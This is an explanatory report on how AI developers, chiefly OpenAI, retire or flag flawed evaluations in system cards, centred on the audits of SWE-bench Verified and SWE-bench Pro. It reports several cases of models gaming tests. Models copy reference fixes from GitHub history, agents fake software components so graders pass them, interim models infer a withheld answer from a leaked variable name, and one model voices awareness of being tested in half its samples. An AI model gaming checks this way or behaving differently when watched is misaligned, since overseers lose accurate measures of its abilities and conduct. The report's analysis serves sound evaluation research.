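# How AI labs disclose retired and flawed evaluations in system cards

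## What system cards report and why labs stop trusting a test

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. Most of the document consists of test results. An evaluation is any test of a model whose result a developer reports, including private question sets and exercises led by experts. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that readers can compare models.

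Many of these tests soon stop being useful. Models improve until they all score near the top, answers leak into training data, or someone examines the failed tasks and finds that the grader was wrong. The developer then has to decide what to tell readers about a test whose scores it has already published, sometimes as part of its case for releasing a model.

### From model cards to system cards

The format descends from Mitchell and colleagues' *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed a standard record so that developers, users and policy makers could compare models on fairness as well as on the usual measures of performance. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the template's nine sections, which range from model details and intended use to caveats and recommendations. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence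 models* (2021), a model card was meant to be a page or two long, with results for separate demographic groups, and the two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the company's most capable public model on September 3, 2026, contains more than fifty figures. System cards have grown longer, and they now also set out the developer's case for releasing the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to publishing, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, its evaluations of each dangerous capability it tracks and its reasons for deploying. OpenAIointed readers to its earlier system cards for the o1 model and the Operator agent to learn about such tests.

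The developer's staff write most of a card, but outside testers supply some of the findings. The Astra card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research (which looks for deceptive behaviour), the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the security firm Irregular. Despite its length, the public card is a summary, since OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on safeguards for the people who decide on the launch. Critics already worried that the short model card served practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs, and a card with fifty figures is unlikely to serve those people any better.

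### Where the scores appear

Capability tables compare the new model with its predecessors, and often with rivals, on work that customers care about, such as coding. Other scores measure how safely the model behaves. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes a test of political even-handedness on its Transparency Hub. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests for the same thing from opposite political sides, and another Claude model grades the answers. The remaining scores help determine whether the model has reached a danger threshold, a level of capability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards.

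The effect of a flaw in an evaluation depends on what the evaluation measures. If a grader rejects correct answers in a capability table, the product looks worse than it is, so the developer has a strong incentive to notice. The same error in a test for a dangerous capability makes the model look safer than it is.

OpenAI sets its danger thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The second version, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework its foundation in May 2026, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

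Anthropic's counterpart is the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it assesses models for catastrophic risks before release. A model meets the policy's CB-1 threshold if it could substantially help a person with only basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers help with making new kinds. A model would cross a separate threshold for autonomy if it could replace large teams of leading researchers, or greatly speed up their work, in fields where rapid advances might do harm.

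Neither company treats a single test score as conclusive. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each automated test, a score it treats as a sign, but not proof, that a model has a dangerous capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the scores with other evidence, including how robust the testing methods were, and makes a recommendation to leadership.

Low scores matter as much as high ones because developers use them to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A test used this way is called a rule-out test. OpenAI had Astra predict how single mutations change the function of SHP2, a human protein, and measured the result by R², roughly the share of the variation in laboratory measurements that the predictions account for. Astra scored 0.40, below the indicative threshold of 0.60, and this was one of OpenAI's reasons for placing the model below Critical in biology.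 The Preparedness Framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to recommend no further action when automated tests stay under their indicative thresholds, so a score that is low for some reason other than a lack of capability can end the inquiry.

### How a task becomes a published number

One biology test in the Astra card shows how a lab can come to distrust a test. OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, the kind people acquire only by doing the work. Astra answered 38 of them (63.33%) correctly. It declined or sidestepped others because OpenAI trains its models to avoid such subjects. OpenAI therefore also published a refusal-adjusted score of 54 questions (90.00%), which counts each refused question as correct and so gives an upper bound on capability. The indicative threshold was 80%, the score of the experts' most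 common answers, so whether Astra passed it depended on how OpenAI counted the 16 questions the model had declined or sidestepped.

Any such figure depends on a decision about what to measure, a set of tasks, a particular version of the model, a harness, a grader and a rule for turning grades into one number. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and prompts during a test and limits its time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

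A test built on a weak proxy has little construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency its makers claim it measures. This flaw can arise before anyone writes a task. In one retired biology test, OpenAI asked models to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins. It scored the designs with BPNet, a family of programs that predict binding, and no laboratory experiment confirmed the predictions. OpenAI expected that it would become harder over time to tell real gains in biological skill from mimicry of BPNet's mistakes.

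A test's tasks may be defective. When OpenAI reviewed OPQA, one of its older tests of whether a model can speed up AI research, it found tasks that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Scores on such a test understate ability, and nobody knows by how much until someone checks the tasks.

Contamination, a model's exposure during training to a test's tasks or answers, usually inflates scores. ExploitBench is a cybersecurity benchmark that asks models to turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, and OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated. In one case, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw catalogued in 2023 and failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and gained control through that one. OpenAI responded by creating a private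 version of the benchmark that uses only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this version, so contamination may explain some of the perfect score but is unlikely to explain all of Astra's improvement over Sol.

Readers also need to know which version of the model was tested. The Preparedness Framework calls for a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may mean a separate variant. OpenAI used such a "helpful-only" variant for the biology tests tied to the Critical level but relied on the refusal adjustment for those tied to High. OpenAI also warns that the figures for older models in its comparison columns may come from later versions of those models, so the same model name can have different scores in two cards without an error in either.

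A test's harness can reveal information the model is not supposed to have. In another of the retired biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, and OpenAI withheld that number so that the model could not exploit it. Some interim versions of the model worked it out anyway, from a variable in the test environment whose name included the phrase "single_true". Astra itself scored 0.0%, so the leak did not visibly inflate the published result, but it still counted against the test. Harness settings can also make scores hard to compare. For PostTrainBench Lite, a test of skill at training other models, OpenAI allows five hours where the full benchmark allows ten, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

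Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. It most affects tests of conduct, since a model that behaves well under observation may not do so elsewhere. Apollo Research found that Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, voiced this awareness in 50.6% of samples. Citing this and its short testing window, Apollo declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI suggests treating an evaluation much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about how it will be graded. The comparison only partly holds, because contamination mostly inflates scores, while a model that believes it is in a toy environment may also act more carelessly than it would in real use.

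The grader can also be flawed. In coding, it is usually a set of automatic checks on the model's program. An overly strict test rejects correct solutions because it requires details the task never stated, such as a particular function name. OpenAI first called this a narrow test. A low-coverage test checks too little, so incomplete solutions pass. Both terms matter in the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two coding benchmarks. Graders outside coding have faults too. SEC-bench Pro asks models to find security flaws, but its public grader could not accurately trace a reported flaw to its source, which OpenAI says capped scores. Graders of open-ended medical answers tend to reward length. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' work, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

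The last step is the rule for reporting scores. OpenAI introduced SRE-Bench in the Astra card to test whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when OpenAI gave it four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counted this way, the benchmark had almost no room left to measure improvement when it first appeared.

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. The top can be below 100%, because errors in tasks or grading can create a noise ceiling, the highest score that still reflects ability. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, its older and more general medical benchmark, is approaching a noise ceiling, although the five models in the card's table score only between 55.8 and 58.3 after adjustment for length. The same models range from 51.8 to 64.7 on HealthBench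 Professional. The narrow spread on HealthBench fits OpenAI's view but is weak evidence by itself, since models of similar ability would also score close together on a sound test. Locating a noise ceiling confidently requires inspecting the tasks and the grading.

### What a developer can do with a distrusted test

The clearest course is to announce that the test is retired, meaning that the developer will no longer run or report it. A useful notice also gives the reason, as when OpenAI dropped the cybersecurity benchmark CVE-Bench because it was saturated. The developer may publish final results with the notice, so that readers see the score alongside the developer's objection to the test.

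A developer can also announce that it may retire a test later. OpenAI does this for TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions on errors in laboratory procedures, which it thinks may be nearing saturation. In the meantime, the developer still uses the score as evidence.

When a lab keeps a test but adds a warning, as OpenAI does with ExploitBench, readers can follow the scores from card to card. But the warning only helps people who see it, and others can easily quote a score of 100% without the paragraph beneath it.

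When a lab revises a test, it keeps all or most of the name and changes the content. MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning problems, keeps the most informative tasks from a benchmark OpenAI published in 2024 and replaces those that were saturated or uninformative. OpenAI also changed the scoring, so the old and new results can't be compared directly. For SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI kept the tasks and improved the grader, which can change every score even though the revision seems smaller.

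Silent removal occurs when a developer drops a test from its later system cards without saying so. A reader can detect this only by comparing the new card with older ones line by line, and the comparison doesn't show why the test is missing. The developer may have judged the test saturated, moved the result to another document, skipped the test for a smaller model, or disliked the score.

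## How audits discredited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI co-created the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and promoted it as the successor to the original SWE-bench. It withdrew its support in February 2026 and then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but retracted that recommendation in July. OpenAI published its reasons both times, and outsiders have since checked many of the same tasks, so this is the best-documented case of a developer losing confidence in a test.

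### From GitHub issue to graded task

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, is built from resolved issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A contributor had resolved each issue with a pull request, a package of changes that contained both the fix and some tests for it. The model is given the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own set of changes, called a patch. It is not given the tests or the contributor's fix, called the reference fix.

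Two groups of tests grade the patch. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes before and after the reference fix and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

This design is weak because contributors wrote the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had complained that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and their test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they chose while discussing the pull request. A model given only the complaint has almost no chance of producing that wording, even if it makes the setting work.

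OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, at the time used SWE-bench as one of several signs that a model had reached Medium risk for autonomy, and unfair tasks made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI therefore worked with the SWE-bench team and hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem.

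At least one developer objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks and to the wording of the issue in 38.3%. Filtering removed 68.3% of the tasks overall. OpenAI picked 500 of the remaining tasks, about 540, for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the most time-consuming ones as it could. With the best open-source harness, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so a shift towards easier tasks can't explain the whole gain.

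The screening was strict but had gaps. The developers had no scale for rating tests that let bad solutions through, and could only mention the problem in a free-text box. They did not need experience with the projects they were judging. OpenAI also warned at launch that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, because all of them came from public code.

### The audit of February 2026

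In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older reasoning models, had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

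The engineers found material flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were overly strict in 35.5% of the 138 tasks. In another 18.8%, they checked functions that the issue never mentioned, a flaw OpenAI called a wide test at the time. Another 5.1% had other problems.

One of the overly strict tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to show the declared types of variables. The contributor who added this wrote a helper function named "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name, although the issue doesn't mention it. A model can make the diagrams show the types and still fail if it doesn't define a function with that name, because Python stops with an import error before it runs any of the tests in the file.

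The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function nthroot_mod(a, n, p) finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is divisible by p, x = 0 is always a solution, but the issue reported that the function missed it, for instance when asked for the fifth roots of 289 (17 × 17) modulo 17. A model can fix this with a short check. But the original pull request also resolved two other issues and extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task describes only one, and OpenAI saw models fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

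The 59.4% figure is the share of flawed tasks among those OpenAI reviewed, not across the whole benchmark. OpenAI reviewed only the 27.6% of tasks that its model found hardest, where unfair tests would be concentrated, and did not review the other 362. The post's summary also overstates one type of flaw. It attributes all 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but the detailed breakdown supports 54.3%, with miscellaneous problems making up the rest.

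Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, extended the search to all 500 tasks. They gave each task's issue and tests to two AI models from different companies and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They counted a task as overspecified (having strict or wide tests) only if both models answered no. On tasks of known quality, the two models together caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. In SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The 30 best submissions to the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

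A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unstated requirements in the flagged tests and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so for comparison they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference is good evidence that the original grader had rejected many correct solutions. The 61% is still an upper bound, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. Claude Opus 5.5 had also been one of the two judges, so the regrading partly repeats its earlier verdict.

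These errors all involve correct solutions that failed the tests. OpenAI chose its tasks by looking at failures, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined patches that the automated grader had passed. It paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review them and reported that many would not be merged. Maintainers can turn down working code for reasons such as style, so this isn't a count of grading errors. SWE-ABS, a 2026 study that Aggarwal and Hu cite, provides a closer measure. Its stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the same 30 submissions. SWE-bench Verified therefore both rejected correct patches and accepted incorrect ones, but OpenAI documented only the first kind of error, which made models look worse.

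Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, was slower to lose confidence in SWE-bench Verified. In an earlier review, it had called the error rate relatively low. By September 2026 it had rated the benchmark "Flawed", but its page *SWE-bench Verified* gives no reason for the rating and still cites the old estimate that 5–10% of tasks contain errors. The 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers found to be flawed alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Either Epoch's estimate was too low or the two organisations counted errors by different standards.

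OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or human, but later results don't support "impossible" for most of them. The testing company Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new models because it was saturated, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page shows Claude Opus 5 in first place with 97.00%. No model could reach that score without passing most of the tasks OpenAI had judged flawed. An agent that passes such a task has guessed the missing details, inferred them from the surrounding code or remembered them from training. OpenAI's other argument against the benchmark was that models could remember such details from training.

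### The search for memorised answers

OpenAI first suspected its own models, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly dated such a parameter to around Django 4.1 and added that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This shows that knowledge from training could supply what the task left out, but not that the model had memorised the benchmark, since a programmer who followed Django closely might also have known about the parameter.

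To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, the issue, the reference fix and the tests. Over 15 turns, it tried to draw out task-specific details, and it could vary the other model's instructions, its own questions and the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had emerged, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adjusted its approach.

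GPT-5 knew the answers and could have revealed them in its questions. OpenAI therefore had another judge check every strong result for signs that GPT-5 had revealed too much, and people reviewed the strong examples in the post.

All three models reproduced code related to the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of a Django task, recited the corrected pattern for validating usernames. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of an issue about a missing username and produced the exact condition in the reference fix, including a check for a missing password that the fragment didn't mention. The Claude example is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted verbatim a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The reference fix deletes those lines, so they were in the project's public code before the fix, and a model taking the test would have them in its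 working copy anyway.

The probe can show that a model saw material from a task during training, but not whether the model would have recalled it in a normal run, without 15 turns of prompting, or how much it would have raised the model's score. A model that reveals nothing may still have seen the answers, since a better question might have drawn them out. OpenAI wrote that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but it gave no figure for the advantage and no count of contaminated tasks for any of the three models. It deliberately left out reasoning models and acknowledged that the questioning model and the tested models probably differed in ability. The results are evidence that every model tested had been exposed to some of the tasks, but they can't be used to rank the models by contamination.

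Ofir Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, rejected the broader argument that public data makes such a benchmark invalid. He wrote in June that models don't memorise the answers, since they scored about 0% at first. This is a fair point about the models of 2023, which had also trained on public code, but it is less convincing for later models, because the tasks and their solutions had circulated for years by then. It also doesn't explain the passages that the three models recited.

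OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same.

### Why OpenAI endorsed SWE-bench Pro

The same post recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests were ready. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, had released it in 2025 to correct faults in earlier benchmarks. The public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the reference fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and people rewrote each issue into a problem statement with a list of requirements. Scale chose public projects whose licences, such as the GPL, might deter companies from training on the code. It also had people check whether the tests were relevant and gave consistent results. At launch, GPT-5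 scored 23.3%, while leading models already scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also switched to SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

Before endorsing SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI ran its contamination probe on it. The cases it found were rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete reference fix from memory. But OpenAI did not report reviewing the tests, even though unfair tests were one of its two objections to SWE-bench Verified and Scale had also taken SWE-bench Pro's tests from the history of real projects. OpenAI conceded only that SWE-bench Pro was "not perfect".

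It gave no reason for the omission. Cost probably played a part, since OpenAI said the audit of SWE-bench Verified had taken several large campaigns of human labelling. The low early scores may have mattered too, because when the best model fails three-quarters of the tasks, another failure doesn't look suspicious. But neither reason ruled out a small check. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI later estimated, a random sample of ten has about a 97% chance of including at least one broken task.

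Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, ran a check of this kind in May 2026. VentureBeat reported that the company drew 30 tasks at random from both DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro, ran ten model configurations on them three times each and used an AI judge to assess whether each patch solved the problem. By the judge's standard, SWE-bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an interest in this outcome, and the error rates depend on the judge's accuracy, but the warning was public six weeks before OpenAI changed its position.

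In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index for a different reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the solution from a project's commit history (the record of its past changes) instead of solving the task.

### The audit and retraction of July 2026

OpenAI published its own findings on July 8 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) and released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

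OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a two-stage audit. An automated filter compared the instructions and tests for all 731 tasks with models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286.

In one review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each task with access to the project's code. They could run the tests and see how neighbouring code handled similar cases, which helped them distinguish reasonable ambiguities from requirements that nobody could have known. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review classified 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

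In the other review, five experienced engineers assessed each task. They had to form a view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference fix before consulting the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI says "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. That is hard to reconcile with the 37 tasks the engineers did not count as broken, unless "flagged" here means only the 200 tasks that the agents had judged broken.

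OpenAI sorted the defects into four groups: overly strict tests, tests with low coverage, underspecified prompts, and misleading prompts. Underspecified prompts left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced. The Decoder describes a misleading prompt in a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary. The instructions called for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

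OpenAI used "underspecified prompts" for what it had called "wide tests" in February. Both names describe the same fault in the SymPy example, but with the new name, OpenAI attributes it to the task description instead of the tests. Comparisons of the two audits by category need to account for this change of name.

The agents and the engineers differed most over low-coverage tests. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' most common label for 4.1%. Such tests inflate scores, so an audit by agents alone would have missed more than half of the inflation that the engineers saw. The 74% agreement that OpenAI reports between the reviews refers to the defect categories that the agents had identified.

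OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The figure depends heavily on the filter, because the company did not recheck the 445 tasks that passed it and gave no error rate for it. Other counts are somewhat higher. Aggarwal and Hu applied their two judges to all 731 tasks and flagged 258, or 35%, for overspecified tests alone, though they had no reliable set of sound SWE-bench Pro tasks on which to measure false alarms. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for software testing, scored every task for the quality of its tests, kept 461 and rejected the other 37%. It was selecting tasks for a new purpose, so it could be more selective. These results are close even though the methods and definitions differ, which is some evidence that OpenAI's estimate is roughly right and may be a little low.

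A "broken" task here can still be passable. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed many of the broken ones.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation less than five months after making it. It advised developers to examine their SWE-bench Pro results carefully. It named no replacement, but called for experienced programmers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models.

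OpenAI says it found the flaws only now because models have become good enough to help look for them. They can inspect prompts, tests, patches and records of failed attempts across a whole benchmark, at a depth that was too expensive before. The later audits support this. Aggarwal and Hu needed only one request to each judge per task. Strong agents also expose defects by attempting the tasks, because an unfair test often goes unnoticed until a good solution fails it. But the explanation accounts for the scale of the July audit better than its timing. OpenAI had known since 2024, from asking programmers to read them, that tests taken from pull requests are often unfair.

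### Scale AI's response

In late October 2026, Scale AI's public page for SWE-bench Pro still did not mention the audit. Scale Labs still described the benchmark as a rigorous and realistic evaluation and gave the top models' score as 23%, although the leaderboard below showed a best score of 61.5%.

The company's substantive answer was a revised benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, reports repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding 89. It mentions OpenAI's 30% figure only while describing another group's repairs, and neither disputes nor endorses it.

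Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 tasks, which is 66% of the benchmark and more than twice OpenAI's estimate. Most of the gap comes from what they counted, which included 223 tasks where the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop the grader from running a project's entire test suite when it needed one part. The categories that correspond to OpenAI's four (unstated requirements, contradictions between instructions and tests, and insufficient tests) contain 190 tasks, or 26%, close to the 200 that OpenAI's agent-assisted review had found. The match is rough because Dan and colleagues put each task under only one heading, but the benchmark's owners still confirmed the scale of the problem, though they didn't say so.

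They also took more care with the repairs than had gone into the original checks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the defects that AI-assisted audits had flagged. When the engineers corrected an instruction, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve the task from the new text alone and pass the hidden tests. If the tests were at fault, the team generally discarded the task because they believed that loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures.

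No model had solved one of the tasks before the team repaired its instructions. The task was to list the applications on a Mac, using the name of an application's folder if its proper name was unreadable. Models followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". After the team added that the suffix should be removed, all five systems it tried solved the task.

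Dan and colleagues also found a large error in the other direction, which OpenAI's audit of the tasks had not covered. One leading model with internet access had copied reference fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the team blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of them. Other agents faked missing software components outside their patches, where the original grader would accept them. The revised harness cuts off the network while the model works and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project.

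On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, so the repaired benchmark was already saturated for the top models when it was released. Its makers recommend it for comparing cheaper models and for catching faults in coding products. They also offer a subset of 51 hard tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even this subset doesn't separate the four strongest systems. The fixes were public before any of these models existed, so the models may have learned them in training, and blocking network access doesn't remove that knowledge.

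## How OpenAI's system cards retire a test or flag its score

OpenAI explained its withdrawal from the two SWE-bench benchmarks in long posts that included counts of the faulty tasks. In its system cards, OpenAI usually gives a dropped test one sentence, and some of these sentences offer no reason beyond the word "saturated". Readers can check a claim of saturation only if OpenAI also publishes the scores behind it.

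Most of the notices appear in three OpenAI system cards from 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* came out on April 23. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* followed on July 9 and covers three models, Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. The GPT-6 Astra card came out on September 3, and its notices vary the most, from bare claims of saturation to a separate section on retired tests.

### Bare notices of saturation

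The Astra card drops four tests and gives saturation as the only reason. Two of them, called Connectors and Search and Function-Calling, measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as the output of a tool. The other two, an internal set of Capture the Flag challenges and the public benchmark CVE-Bench, tested cybersecurity skills. In a Capture the Flag challenge, the solver must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI published no Astra scores for the four tests, so a reader checking the claim has to go back to the July card.

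The older scores support OpenAI's case for Connectors. They rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2, and reached 1.000 for both GPT-5.5 and Sol. The case for Search and Function-Calling is weaker. Sol scored 0.910, Terra 0.946 and Luna 0.897, so scores could still improve. Astra may have closed the gap, but OpenAI did not publish its score.

OpenAI now relies on attacks generated by GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. It added this test to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3. A month later, OpenAI reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which arrive through outside material, and 99.99% of its direct attacks, which come from the user. OpenAI described the direct test as saturated too. In a harder outside test, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5%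 of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

The Capture the Flag set shows how quickly models can saturate a replacement test. In April, OpenAI reported only the professional-level challenges because the high-school and college levels had become too easy for models. GPT-5.5 had already saturated the professional level too, so OpenAI did not run it on GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting of the same model that uses more computation. In July, OpenAI switched to 63 harder challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older coding model, had rarely solved. Sol scored 96.7%, and OpenAI retired the new set eight weeks later.

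OpenAI had already told readers in July that Sol saturated the Capture the Flag set, so the brief notice in September was adequate. It had given no such warning about CVE-Bench, saying only that the GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier ones and that it ran 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems with the rest. The missing Astra scores do limited harm in both cases, because OpenAI used these tests to judge whether a model had reached the High level of cybersecurity capability, and it placed Astra at Critical, the level above.

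### Tests that OpenAI replaced

OpenAI's tests for disallowed content went through the same cycle earlier. The Standard evaluations became "relatively saturated", so OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks, made up of difficult conversations based on real use. All three cards repeat this explanation. The new set restored room for improvement in some categories but not all. In OpenAI's April results, harassment scores ranged from 0.706 for GPT-5.1 to 0.822 for GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored a perfect 1.000 on extremism.

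OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates are therefore higher than in ordinary use. Choosing cases this way also lowers the scores of the older models whose failures guided the choice, so a new model can look better partly because nobody selected the cases for its failures. In the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges this effect for a different test, a fixed set of prompts meant to defeat a model's refusals. It says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and Sol are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. The 63 Capture the Flag challenges have the same bias against GPT-5.3-Codex.

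VulnLMP, a cybersecurity test, gave models several days to look for serious flaws in widely used, well-defended software. In July it was the only cybersecurity test that OpenAI assigned to the Critical level, and OpenAI counted Sol's failure to produce a complete attack as evidence that the model was below that level. In September OpenAI retired VulnLMP, without naming any fault in it, in favour of automated benchmarks and assessments led by its own experts. Three of the four public benchmarks that replaced it, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro, had appeared in the July card as "informational" tests without a threshold.

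The new expert-led assessment looks much like VulnLMP, since both have the model work for many hours on real, hardened software. The main difference is that the experts may supervise and check the model but may not give it ideas. OpenAI had described the VulnLMP runs as "supervised and redirected over time", so the new assessment is a better test of what a model can do alone. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for the change, though it would be a good one. Because there is no Astra score on VulnLMP, nobody outside the company can tell how much Astra improved on the test that Sol had failed.

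OpenAI removed two tests of AI research skill in July. Monorepo-Bench asked models to reproduce real changes to a large internal code collection. OPQA, short for OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consisted of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. OpenAI said in one sentence that Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated and that some OPQA problems could not be solved under the test conditions. It reused that sentence almost word for word in the Astra card.

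In the OPQA notice, OpenAI identifies a defect, which is more useful than a claim of saturation. But it doesn't say how many of the 20 problems were defective, so it is hard to tell what the old scores show about research skill. The best result in the April card was 5.8%, from GPT-5.3-Codex. That would be about 6% of the solvable problems if two were impossible, but about 23% if 15 were.

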